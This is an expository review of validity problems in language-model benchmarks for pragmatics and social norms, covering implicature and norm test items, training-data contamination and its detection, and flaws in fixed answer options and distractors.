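# Validity threats in benchmarks of social norms and pragmatic understanding

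## What the tests ask and what would make their scores valid

Pragmatics is the study of how context and a speaker's intentions shape what an utterance conveys. A social norm is a shared standard of appropriate behaviour in a situation. Researchers test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on both, mostly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions used to produce a score. A high score suggests that a model can infer what people mean or how they expect one another to behave, but it can mislead if the training data included the questions or the wording of the options revealed the answers. A low score can also mislead if the official answers are wrong.

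*On the Dangers of Naïve Replication* (Korde and Resnik, 2025) explains implied meaning with an exchange in which one person asks "Do you want to have dinner tonight?" and the other replies "I have an exam tomorrow." If this were a test item, the exchange would be the context, the question would be whether the reply means yes or no, and the options would be "yes" and "no". The answer key, which is the set of answers that the benchmark counts as correct, would be "no".

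The reply means "no", although none of its words do. The philosopher Paul Grice described in 1975 how a hearer works this out. Taken literally, the reply changes the subject, which breaks the maxim of Relation, one of the maxims Grice thought speakers follow, which tells them to be relevant. The hearer assumes that the speaker is still cooperating and looks for a reading that makes the reply relevant. The hearer knows that people study on the evening before an exam and that dinner would use up that evening, and so concludes that the speaker is turning the invitation down. An implicature is something that a speaker conveys without saying it and that the hearer works out from context.

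A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting themselves. "I have an exam tomorrow" can imply that the speaker is declining an invitation, but they can still add "but I'd love to." Adding those words to "No, I don't want to" would be a contradiction. Korde and Resnik therefore proposed that a model that has recovered the implicature should give a cancelling sentence a higher probability after an implied refusal than after an explicit one. They could not test this on the leading models of the time because the companies that sold access to them did not release the probabilities.

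The same reply can carry different implicatures depending on the question it answers. *Conversational implicatures in English dialogue* (George and Mamidi, 2019) gives the example "I've cleared the table." After a question about clearing the table and washing the dishes, it implies that the dishes are still dirty. After "Am I in time for supper?" it implies that supper is over. A model that gets such an item right without seeing the question cannot have worked out the speaker's meaning.

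### Other kinds of implied meaning

A presupposition is an assumption that a sentence takes for granted. *Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey by Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), gives the example "The Queen of England is bald", which presupposes that England has a queen. The denial, "The Queen of England is not bald", presupposes the same thing. Linguists use negation in this way to distinguish what a sentence presupposes from what it asserts.

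In irony, the speaker means something close to the opposite of what they say. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) includes an item in which two children fight in the back of a car and their father remarks, "Oh, it is so pleasant here." An indirect request is phrased as a question or a remark. In another item, Nate is on his way to the door when his wife points to the full garbage bag and asks whether he is going out.

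That item has four options. The correct one is that she wants Nate to take the garbage out, and the literal reading is that she wants to know his plans. The other two are distractors, wrong options that here have no basis in what she is doing. One is that she wants him to bring friends over, and the other is that she wants him to spend more time with the family. Because each wrong option has a type, a researcher can see how a model goes wrong as well as how often. The strongest models in the comparison were Flan-T5 XL and text-davinci-002, both long since replaced. When they erred, they mostly picked the literal reading, as people did.

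In the faux pas test, which comes from clinical psychology, respondents judge whether someone in a story unknowingly said something they should not have said. *What Do You Have in Mind?*, a review of such measures, gives the example of Kim, who has baked an apple pie for her uncle. As she carries it out, he remarks that he loves pies, except apple ones. The examiner asks whether anyone said something awkward, then who said it, why it was awkward and why the person said it, and finally whether the uncle knew what kind of pie it was. The usual set has ten stories with a faux pas and ten without, so a respondent who sees offence everywhere does badly on half of the stories. To pass, a respondent has to keep track of both the uncle's ignorance and Kim's hurt. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, the faux pas test was the only one in the battery on which GPT-4, released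 in 2023, scored below people.

### Three forms of norm test

The simplest norm test describes an act and asks whether it was acceptable. In one item from Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024), *NORMAD*, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he liked the food. When the setting is Egypt, the answer key marks this as unacceptable because a guest there should leave a little food to signal abundance.

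Other tests use rating scales, which suit norms that come in degrees. For *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers rate how good or bad an act is, such as running a blender at five in the morning, how many people would agree, and how much pressure the culture exerts for or against it. They found morally neutral acts that people feel strong pressure to perform or avoid, a difference that a single "acceptable or not" label would not capture.

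A norm test can also require the model to follow a norm in conversation. Suppose a user asks for help with a refund and mentions that her father died last week. A model that correctly answers, when asked, that condolences are in order may still reply to her with only instructions for the form. Only a test that scores the reply itself would catch this. Such tests are harder to score, because a person or another model has to judge each reply.

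### The main benchmarks

Hu and colleagues took their examples of the father in the car and the bag of garbage from PragMega, an expert-written set that covers seven phenomena: white lies, indirect requests, irony, breaches of Grice's maxims, metaphor, humour, and the coherence of two sentences. The Pragmatics Understanding Benchmark (*PUB*; Sravanthi, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) is much larger. Ten of its fourteen tasks concern implicature, and the other four deal with presupposition and reference, including words like "here" and "you" whose meaning depends on the speaker and the place.

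George and Mamidi gathered their dialogues from film scripts and from listening exercises for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and paired each reply with its implied meaning. Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, turned this collection into a yes/no test. They kept the 718 entries whose implicature is "yes" or "no", set 118 aside for development and wrote two versions of each of the rest. In one item, Esther invites Juan to her party on Friday and he replies, "I have to work." One version ends by saying that this means no, and the other that it means yes. A model passes the item if it assigns the correct version the higher probability. For models whose probabilities were unavailable, Ruis and colleagues read the answer from the generated text. Human participants averaged 86.2% on the test.

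Social IQa (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) asks about motives, feelings and likely next steps in everyday events. For example, if Alex has spilled food all over the floor, will Alex want to taste it, mop it up or run around in it? Social Chemistry 101 is a collection of norms rather than a test, though others can build tests from it. Its entries are "rules of thumb" that crowd workers wrote in response to real situations, many from advice columns and Reddit forums, and they reflect the norms of English-speaking North America. NormAd covers etiquette in 75 countries. It presents each situation with one of three amounts of help: the country alone, the country and a general value such as respect for the host, or the exact rule that applies.

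| Benchmark | Form of answer | Size | Source of the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| PragMega | One of two to five options | Seven tasks of 20 to 40 items | Expert researchers |
| PUB | One option from a list | About 28,000 items | Older datasets and new annotators |
| George and Mamidi, yes/no version | "Yes" or "no" | 600 test items | Linguistics students |
| Social IQa | One of three options | 37,588 items | Crowd workers, by majority vote |
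| Social Chemistry 101 | Written rules, labels and ratings | 292,000 rules of thumb | Crowd workers |
| NormAd | "Yes", "no" or "neutral" | 2,633 situations | Labels fixed before GPT-4 Turbo wrote the stories; people checked a sample |

### Validity, and how a test loses it

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the concept for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Criterion validity is the degree to which a score predicts performance on an outside task that needs the same ability. Suppose one model gets 90% on items like the dinner exchange and another gets 70%. Construct validity depends on whether the 20-point gap comes from a difference in how well the models work out what speakers mean. Researchers could check criterion validity by putting both models in a customer-service chat and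 counting how often each notices that a customer has politely said no. The higher-scoring model might also do better there because it is more capable in general, so criterion validity does not establish construct validity.

Researchers disagree about what pragmatic understanding is. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (Gvoždiak, 2025) argues that Grice's account assumes human speakers and is a poor fit for systems built to predict text. Hu and colleagues drew a milder conclusion from their results, that some pragmatic behaviour can arise without explicit representations of what others think. To judge a benchmark, it is enough to define competence as an ability that carries over to new cases of the same kind. Under this definition, a model need not reason as Grice's hearer does, but it must handle replies that nobody has used as test items. A shortcut, by contrast, is a cue that yields the right answer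 on the test without the ability.

A test can fail by measuring something besides the ability it is meant to measure. Sap and colleagues trained BERT-large, a model from 2018, on the Social IQa training questions, then hid the situation and the question so that it saw only the three possible answers. It got 45.5% right, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 66.0% when it saw the full item, so some of its success required no understanding of a social situation. The extra thing measured can also be a worthwhile ability. NormAd items that give only the country require a model to know that country's table manners, while items that state the rule require it only to compare a story with a sentence, and people got 95.6% of those right. An average over the two kinds of item would be hard to interpret.

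A test can also leave out part of the ability it is meant to measure. *Three distinct components of pragmatic language use* reports a study, led by Floyd and Jouravlev, in which 776 people each spent eight hours on tasks with non-literal language. According to MIT News, pragmatic skill fell into three clusters, which draw on social conventions, knowledge of how the physical world works, and tone of voice. A written benchmark can hardly test the use of tone. Most also test only how well a model interprets language. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) notes that evaluations have done little to examine systematically how judging language differs from producing it.

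Researchers lose some of an item's meaning when they simplify it for scoring. One entry in the George and Mamidi set has the question "Did you drink the milk I kept on the table?" and the answer "The cat seems to be happy." They annotate the answer as meaning that the speaker did not drink the milk and that the cat may have. A yes-or-no label keeps the denial but omits the suggestion about the cat, which takes some inference to understand.

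Flaws in a benchmark can lower scores as well as raise them. Korde and Resnik found an entry in the same set where someone asks whether a family has found another school for the children and gets the reply "We're still shopping around." The answer key has "yes", so a model that understands the reply is marked wrong. They also ran Command R+, a 2024 model from the company Cohere, with prompts that began "Finish the following text:". It got at most 1.5% right, because its continuations almost never contained a usable "yes" or "no". When they changed the instruction to "Finish the following text with yes or no:", it scored about 79%, a gain that came from the wording of the prompt and not from a better understanding of pragmatics.

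Errors in opposite directions can hide each other. Suppose a model works out the meaning in 70 of 100 items. The answer key is wrong on eight of those, so the model loses eight points, but it gains eight on the other 30 because careless wording gives away the answers. Its score of 70 matches the number of items it understood, yet the marks on 16 items don't reflect its understanding. A second model that understood the same items but picked up fewer clues from the wording would score lower.

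### What benchmark builders do about it

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how much attention the people who build language-model benchmarks in general pay to validity. They started with 46,114 articles published up to 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, and screening by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, left 522. A team of 29 experts then read these, kept 445 and answered a fixed list of questions about each: what the benchmark is meant to measure, what the task is, how the scoring works and what the article claims.

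Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, though the reviewers considered nearly half of those definitions contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Exact matching against a key was part of the scoring in 81.3%, so the quality of the key matters a good deal. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About half (53.4%) offered some evidence that the benchmark was valid, 32.4% compared models with people, and 31.2% compared the results with a more realistic setting. The 31.2% figure is the review's closest approximation to a count of articles that checked criterion validity.

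Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, each with a checklist. Builders should define the phenomenon and its parts and measure nothing else, for example by testing separately whether a model can produce the required answer format. The items should represent the whole range of the task. Anyone who reuses an older dataset should report its weaknesses. Test items, their answers or close copies may be in a model's training data, so everyone should check for this contamination and keep some items back. Builders should also use statistics to compare models, analyze errors to see whether models fail because they lack the ability or for some other reason, and argue explicitly in the article that the scores support their claims.

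The percentages are less precise than their decimal places suggest. One main reviewer coded each article, and on the 46 that two people coded, agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and it gives no separate figures for pragmatics or norms. It also records what builders did and reported, but doesn't measure how far their scores are off. Ruis and colleagues would do rather well in such a review because they collected human answers, varied the prompts, kept the ambiguous items, and looked for word cues that might give the answer away and found none. The data they used included the example of the family still looking for a school.

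## Test items that models met in training

George and Mamidi published their dialogues in 2019, so web text collected since then may include the reply "We're still shopping around" along with its wrong label. A model trained on a copy might answer "yes" only because "yes" followed those words, and the benchmark would count this as a correct reading. How much such contamination inflates a score depends on the training data, which outside researchers can seldom inspect.

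### How items get into training data

Whole benchmark files, with questions and answers, are in public code repositories. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, also point to blog posts, teaching materials, and developers who deliberately add test questions to the training data. A model trained on a copy with answers can learn to connect the wording of a question with its answer. Test questions also get into training data by accident. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that 175 of 450 questions in a logic test shared a run of 13 consecutive words with the training data. The developers had drawn the test and the training data from the same pool, which they had assumed was for testing only. When they removed the 175 questions, the scores of the model versions they were comparing changed by 0.7 to 22.2 points.

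Sometimes the training data includes only a benchmark's source text, such as the 45 animated-film scripts used for George and Mamidi's dialogues or the Chinese sitcom *My Own Swordsman*, the source of every item in *Do Large Language Models Understand Conversational Implicature* (2024). A script has no test questions or answer key, but it shows what happens next. If a character gets an evasive reply and walks off disappointed, a model trained on the scene has in effect been trained on the answer, which is that the reply meant no.

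Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, wrote new items from the same sitcom and from *The Big Bang Theory*. They shortened the scenes and changed the characters' names to make the scenes harder for models to recognise. The right option in each humour item is the original punchline, so a model that had memorised the episode would have the answer. Yet the eight models did worst on humour, averaging 41.7% in English, compared with 54.4% for irony and 52.7% for breaches of Grice's maxims. Humour items have five options and the others four, but this explains only a little of the gap. The models therefore do not seem to have relied much on recalling the scripts.

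Clinical stories reach training data through research papers. *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind* (2023) raises this worry about tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel. The papers often include the answers. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023) retells a faux pas story about a guest, two hosts and an apple pie, explains why a remark in it is awkward, and adds that the remark would have been harmless if the hosts had made a cheesecake. Training on that paper exposes a model to the item, its answer and a variant.

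The Sally-Anne test is the best-known story of this kind. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the question is where Sally will look for it. According to *ToMBench* (2024), GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 could write close copies of the story on request. A model trained on many such copies could learn the rule of thumb that whoever left the room will look where the object was before, which works on any story with the same plot.

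Paraphrases can pass on an answer as well. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible values and no indication of which was right. For each model and programming language, Singh trained two versions on the answers to different halves of the tasks, so each answer was in the training data of only one version. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points. The gain was almost the same when Singh paraphrased the tasks (3.2 to 10.3 points), and fell to 2.8 to 5.6 points when the tasks had a different database layout or programming interface. These figures do not carry over directly to pragmatics, because the training repeated each answer many times and the models had no other way of finding it, whereas a model can often work out an implicature without training on the answer.

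Norm researchers also publish tables of ratings, such as the one in Social Chemistry 101. A model trained on such a table could learn the average rating for running a blender at five in the morning and still fail to judge running a lawnmower at six. But a table that large might also teach it something general about noise and neighbours.

Developers can also train a model on the type of question that it used to fail. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) calls this "training away" an evaluation, and warns that writing new items will not fix the problem. *XToM* (2025) translates three English theory-of-mind tests into Chinese, German, French and Japanese. By its estimate, small models trained on ToMi, NegotiationToM or both improved by around 10 to 50% on the third test, FANToM. Some of this improvement may be a real gain in ability, since FANToM uses different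 conversations, and some may come from practice with the type of question.

### Knowing a norm or having seen the item

A remembered answer is plainly a problem in a test of reasoning. It is harder to judge in a test of norms, because people learn norms largely by being told, and language models learn them from text. For example, one model might have been trained on a travel guide that advises guests in Egypt to leave a little food, and another on the NormAd item about Michael's empty plate in Egypt, with its label. Both would answer the item correctly, but only the first would have learned the norm. Comparing the item with the training text may not distinguish the two cases, since the guide could share more words with the item than a reworded copy of the item does.

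The two models differ in whether their knowledge carries over to new cases. The model trained on the guide should also accept a guest leaving some rice at a wedding in Cairo, but there is no particular reason to expect this of the other model. This is why researchers are interested in rewritten items and in invented norms, which models could not have learned from any earlier text.

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested whether 21 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had memorized the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks people about matters such as harm, fairness and loyalty. They gave each model the questionnaire's name and an item number and asked for the wording. The answers had an average similarity of 0.17 to the real items, lower than the 0.30 for a general description of each moral foundation,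 so on average the models could not recite the questionnaire. But when shown an item and asked to name its foundation, they scored 0.95 out of 1.

Han and colleagues treat the second result as a sign of contamination and compare it with random guessing, which would give 0.2. That baseline is too low, because someone who had never seen the questionnaire could still match an item about cruelty to the foundation called "Harm/Care". The same task with newly written items would be a better baseline.

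### Searching the training data

When the training data is open, researchers can search it for test items. They split each item into overlapping n-grams, look these up in the data, and calculate what share of the item the matching n-grams cover. An item counts as contaminated if that share is above a chosen threshold. In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) then subtract a model's score on the clean items from its score on the whole benchmark and call the difference the estimated performance gain.

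A search for long n-grams misses a lot. Singh and colleagues found that searches missed items that affected scores when they used n-grams of more than eight tokens (words or pieces of words) or ignored strings that occurred only once. Such searches miss paraphrases and translations altogether. Implicature items are also hard to detect because they are short. "Did you drink the milk I kept on the table?" has ten words and "The cat seems to be happy" has six, so neither contains a 13-gram. The two together do, but a script with a speaker's name or a stage direction between them would break the match.

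Shorter n-grams produce false positives because they match stock phrases that appear in many unrelated texts. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's report on GPT-3, flagged more than half of the items in a quarter of its benchmarks, but removing the flagged items barely changed most of the scores. Singh and colleagues reduce the problem by counting only the longest match in each item, so that scattered phrases from unrelated pages are not added together.

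The result of a search for test items in training data depends heavily on the search settings and the corpus. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) describes a search for 13-word matches to twelve benchmarks in samples of up to a million documents from each of four corpora. For nine of the benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of the items matched in any sample.

Finding a test item in a model's training data does not show that the item changed the model's score. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers deliberately added test items to training data. Models used the leaked items more when the models were larger or the items were repeated more often, but enough later training on other text could weaken or even reverse the effect. A higher score on matching items also does not prove that the leak caused it,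 because familiar phrasing may be enough to make an item easier, whether or not the model has seen that item. In *Lexical Popularity*, Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026) sorted test items by how common their 7-grams were in the training data of four open models. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, accuracy was up to 20% higher on the items with more common wording.

### Testing without the training data

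The training data of most leading models is secret, so researchers look for signs of exposure in the models' behavior. The simplest method is to ask a model for a test item. In the *XToM* study, researchers asked DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o for an example from each test and its answer, 100 times per language, and people checked whether the responses matched real items. For ToMi, which dates from 2019, 30 of DeepSeek R1's English responses and 36 of GPT-4o's matched. None did for FANToM and NegotiationToM. The Chinese figures for ToMi were about as high, at 33 and 34, although the researchers had only just translated the test, so exposure in one language can evidently show up in another.

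However, some of the ToMi matches were only to the pattern of a story, which a model could learn from a description of the test. When the researchers instead gave the first sentence of an English story and asked for the next one, the matches fell to 10 and 12 out of 100. The zeros for the other two tests are weaker evidence than they look, because having seen an item may help a model answer it even if the model can't recite it.

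A related method hides part of an item and asks the model to fill it in. Reddy M and Karmakar tested six models this way on 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 academic subjects. They hid a wrong option in one version and a word of the question in the other, and on average flagged 72.5% of the questions as memorised. Their web search had flagged only 13.8%. They assumed that a model that had not seen a question before would almost never guess the hidden word, but people often fill in missing words. They had no unpublished questions to measure how often a model would guess correctly.

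In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) hid words in pairs of sentences and asked Qwen3.8-27B to restore them. The model got 43 to 70% right, depending on the test. Many of the hidden words also appeared in the other sentence of the pair, so the model could copy them. When the researchers hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, the model got 23 to 35% right.

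The MMLU audit is open to doubt for other reasons. DeepSeek R1 restored none of the 513 hidden words and answered only 29.2% of a separate set of original questions correctly, barely better than guessing. Reddy M and Karmakar attribute these results to a special kind of memorisation, but a scoring script that misread R1's answers would produce the same numbers. They also calculated the gain from contamination, rather than measuring it, by multiplying accuracy, contamination rate and a constant of 0.4. Accuracy fell most on ethics and law questions when GPT-4o reworded them, which they link to high contamination in those fields. But the ethics questions came from Moral Scenarios, and the high rates they cite are for Philosophy and Moral Disputes, based on nine questions each.

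Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, used a less direct test with 100 multiple-choice questions. In the clean condition, one copy of a model passed each question to another copy, which answered it. In the noisy condition, one or more copies first deleted parts of the question, reworded the rest and added irrelevant material. Several models did better with the noisy questions than with the clean ones. Song and colleagues infer that the fragments triggered memories of the original questions. However, the noisy condition could also involve more passes over each question, which might help for reasons unrelated to memory.

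Likelihood tests use the probability that a model gives to each word. Unfamiliar text usually contains a few words with very low probability, and text from the model's training data should contain fewer. One such test, Min-K%, averages the probabilities of an item's least likely words and treats a high average as a sign of exposure. But an ordinary sentence such as "I have an exam tomorrow" would score high with any model. *LogitTrace* (2025) therefore counts text as memorised only if the model also gives it a clearly higher probability than plausible alternatives. Later stages of training can also hide the signal, and many companies do not release the probabilities. Singh and colleagues consider current methods that do not search the training data ineffective for accurate detection.

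One likelihood test compares the probability a model assigns to a whole benchmark file in its published order with the probability it assigns when the questions are shuffled. A model that wasn't trained on the file should not assign a higher probability to the published order, so if it does, the file was probably in its training data. False alarms are rare, but the test will miss a benchmark that appeared in the training data only in scattered pieces.

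Researchers can also compare tests from before and after a model's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Li and Flanigan in which models did surprisingly well on datasets that predated their training data. But old and new tests differ in other ways, and builders often make new tests harder because models have mastered the old ones. A recently published test can also contain old items. PILAPS came out in November 2026, but 718 of its 943 English items come from George and Mamidi's dialogues.

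### Memory against shortcuts

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis come closest to separating memory from other explanations, though they studied natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Earlier models had done surprisingly well on MNLI, a test of this kind, even after researchers removed all the nouns. The models may have recognised the items, or the remaining words may have been enough to indicate the answers.

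The two researchers compared models by calculating how much of its lead over guessing each model kept. With three possible answers, guessing gives about 33%, so a model that falls from 93% to 63% keeps half of its lead. The seven large language models that answered without reasoning first kept 36 to 70% on MNLI without nouns. They kept 14 to 29% on ANLI, a newer test designed to avoid giveaway wording. RoBERTa, a small older model trained for the task, also kept more of its lead on MNLI than on ANLI.

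If memorization explained this, MNLI should be more exposed than ANLI. The researchers tested OLMo 3 but used OLMo 2's public training data as a stand-in for its training data, searching for test items with 13-gram counts. They found the first sentences of 21% of MNLI items and 72% of items in ANLI's first round. For both tests, they found only 1 to 4% of the long second sentences, which annotators had written for the tests. ANLI's first sentences come from Wikipedia, so the training data often contained its source text but rarely the items themselves. The researchers also made 80 comparisons between items with and without a match. Seven showed a reliable difference, some in each direction, while chance alone would produce about four.

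Next they built 368 items that no model could have seen. They took sentences from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026, excluded any that shared a 13-gram with OLMo's training data, and had two other models write each item's second sentence. Volunteers checked the labels. Some items imitated MNLI's style, while others avoided its best-known giveaways. When the nouns were removed, all eight language models kept more of their lead on the MNLI-style items (50 to 75%) than on the others (37 to 57%). Memorization cannot explain this difference, because both sets of items were new.

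This makes memorisation unlikely to be the main reason models cope as well as they do with damaged MNLI items. It is weaker evidence about intact items, where exposure might still raise scores. The counts also miss paraphrases, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis do not rule out that the models with secret training data memorised MNLI.

### Exposure on pragmatics and norm benchmarks

Very little research on contamination has dealt with pragmatics or norms. The best figure is for Social IQa, from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta flagged 63% of the items for 8-gram overlap with the training data and estimated that contamination raised scores by 2.0 to 2.6 points, depending on the size of the model. Because only 63% of the items were flagged, the models must have scored about three to four points higher on those items than on the clean ones.

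Even that is a rough estimate. It may be too high, since Meta chose the threshold that gave the largest significant gain, and everyday phrasing may have made the flagged items easier anyway. But paraphrased copies would count as clean, which would hide part of the effect.

There seems to be no published count of the test items that models met in training for PragMega, PUB, NormAd or Social Chemistry 101. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it used public datasets and could not check them for contamination. Without a count, a result like one in PILAPS is hard to interpret. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 98.6% on English humour, irony and maxim items from PragMega, and 86.7% on the new sitcom items for the same three phenomena. The model may have been trained on the PragMega items, but the sitcom dialogues may also be harder.

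## Fixed answer options

PragMega and the sitcom items in PILAPS differ in source and difficulty, but both supply the possible answers, which changes the task. In one item, Nate's wife points to the garbage and asks whether he is going out. Nate has to work out for himself that she is asking him to take out the garbage, whereas a model only has to choose that interpretation from four options.

*How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* compares how well models judge language with how well they produce it, using the same items. One of its three tasks uses questions with a false presupposition, such as "How old is the current king of France?" As a speaker, a model should reply that there is no king. As a listener, it judges whether a given reply accepted or rejected the false assumption. Many of the 14 models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did substantially better as listeners. A correct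 judgement on an item did not reliably predict a good reply to it.

The gap between recognition and production was especially wide for false presuppositions, but that task covered only Mistral-7B, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, which are all old models. The listener's prompt also stated the false assumption, so the listener did not have to spot it. In another task, the "speaker" chose between two given words, such as "a" and "the", so that test of production also used fixed options. The study is therefore evidence for the gap, but it doesn't show how large the gap is in current models.

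### Correcting for guessing

Listed options also let a model score points with no idea of the answer. With k options, random guessing gets 1/k of the items right. The usual correction assumes that a model knows the answer to a share p of the items and guesses evenly on the rest, so its accuracy is a = p + (1 − p)/k. Solving for p gives:

p = (a − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k)

Corrected for chance, a score of 56% on a three-option test becomes (0.56 − 0.333)/(1 − 0.333), or about 34%. A score at chance becomes zero, and a perfect score stays at 100%.

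Correcting for chance matters most when comparing tasks with different numbers of options. The eight models that Cao and colleagues tested averaged 74.3% on PragMega's English coherence items, which have two options, and 61.3% on its humour items, which have five. After correction, the averages are 48.5% and 51.6%, so coherence no longer looks like the easier task.

However, models seldom guess evenly among the options. Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, ran NormAd on seven models. With only the country as context, GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, judged 55.9% of the stories correctly, or 34% after correction for guessing. But it got 96.5% of the "yes" items right, 62.3% of the "no" items and 1.0% of the neutral ones, because it almost never chose "neutral". The corrected score does not show this gap between fairly good judgement on two labels and near-total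 failure on the third.

### Preferences for a position or a letter

A model that is unsure may favour the first option or the letter A. Suppose it knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and picks A on the other 40. If A is right on a quarter of those 40, the model scores 70, which is also the expected score if it had guessed at random. If A is right on 40% of them, it scores 76, and if A is right on 10%, it scores 64, even though its understanding is the same in each case.

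Spreading the correct answers evenly over the positions removes the advantage of favoring one position from the average score, but position can still distort an analysis of errors. If the literal reading always came first, a preference for the first option would look like a preference for literal readings. Brglez and Vintar (2025), in *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice*, dealt with both problems in their Slovene version of PragMega by shuffling the options so that correct answers and each type of wrong answer appeared in different positions. A stricter method is to present every item in several orders and give credit only when the model picks the correct answer every time. This requires more model runs, but it also measures how much the order matters, which a single shuffle cannot.

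### Distractors that nobody would pick

In one PragMega irony item, John finishes a race far ahead of the others and a friend laughs and tells him, "You are so slow!" The options are that John is an outstanding runner, that he is not a good runner, that he needs new running shoes and that he needs a new computer. A model that rules out the shoes and the computer and then guesses between the other two will get about half of such items right. Correcting that 50% for guessing among four options gives 33%, although the model has not detected any irony.

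The item has a second weakness. The story already establishes that John won easily, so a model could pick "outstanding runner" by matching the options to the plot, without using the friend's remark.

Good distractors do more than make guessing harder. Cao and colleagues group the wrong options in PILAPS into four types. In one item, Peter's mother plans to serve boiled sprouts and Peter says he has a terrible stomach-ache. The right answer is that he wants to avoid the sprouts.

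- A literal distractor takes the words at face value: Peter is in pain.
- A wrong-pragmatic distractor looks behind the words but finds the wrong motive: Peter is afraid of getting into trouble for eating the sprouts.
- An associative distractor merely shares a theme with the story, like John's running shoes.
- A non-sequitur has nothing to do with what the speaker meant, like John's computer.

A model that picks the literal distractor fails to detect that Peter is making an excuse, whereas one that picks the wrong-pragmatic distractor detects that he has a motive but misidentifies it. The first kind of error could be harmful in a chatbot, because a model that takes an indirect refusal literally may go ahead with something the user has just turned down.

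On the English items that Cao and colleagues took from PragMega, 78.9% of the models' errors were literal. On the English sitcom items about breaches of Grice's maxims, the models' errors were 65.2% literal, 24.7% wrong-pragmatic and 10.1% associative. The ten people who took the same items made similar errors, at 59.5%, 26.2% and 14.3%. Models and people differed much more on irony in Chinese, where literal readings made up 75.6% of the models' errors and 15.0% of people's. But the Chinese speakers got 90% of those items right, so the 15.0% represents only about three of their roughly 20 errors.

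Error types can also show how a change of prompt affects models' answers. When Cao and colleagues told models to consider what the speaker was thinking and intending, the share of literal errors fell. On the PragMega items, the errors shifted towards the other three types, so giving up the literal reading is evidently easier than finding the intended one. A general instruction to reason step by step slightly raised the share of literal errors.

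These shares depend on which answer options each item includes. Some metaphor items have two literal distractors, so a model that chose wrong answers at random would make more literal errors on them. Literal options also tend to repeat the speaker's words, which may make a model more likely to choose them. Cao and colleagues note that their analysis records which option a model chose but does not reveal the process behind the choice.

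A test also needs items whose literal reading is correct, or a model could score well by always rejecting the literal reading. In SloPragEval, a second Slovene test by Brglez and Vintar, a fifth of the 300 items are literal. Some of its items have "None of the above" as the last option, so answering correctly requires checking whether any of the listed readings fits.

### Answering from the options alone

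When Sap and colleagues showed BERT-large only the answer options of Social IQa items, its margin over random guessing was 37% of its margin with the full items. But the model had been trained on the benchmark's own questions, so it could have learned the habits of the people who wrote them. A model without that training can only use clues in the options themselves.

A clue in the answer options may draw on real social knowledge. When the options are to taste the food, mop it up or run around in it, most people would guess "mop it up" without being told that Alex had spilled anything. They can guess from knowing how people usually behave, without understanding Alex's situation.

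Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, tried to separate harmless clues from harmful ones. In their example, the answer options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. Without seeing the question, a model could pick the soda can because it is the only drink in the list, or because the model infers that the question is probably about recycling. Balepur and colleagues count only the first route as a shortcut, because in the second the model reconstructs the question and then answers it.

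Their toolkit uses language models to check each item for three flaws:

- Contamination: a model searches the web for the question and answer, then judges whether the results contain the item or a near copy.
- Shortcuts: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet try to answer from the options and guess the question. The toolkit flags the item if they succeed by majority vote but guess a different question.
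- Writing errors: models apply 19 rules that educators use for exam questions, such as having one right answer, plausible distractors and no grammatical giveaways.

Balepur and colleagues applied these checks to up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks. The toolkit flagged shortcuts in 23% of the items from Social IQa, the only one of the 12 devoted to social understanding. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, models could answer 83% of the items from the options alone, but only 6% still counted as shortcuts after the check on the guessed question. The toolkit found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online. In seven of the 12 benchmarks, it found two or more writing errors in over 90% of the items.

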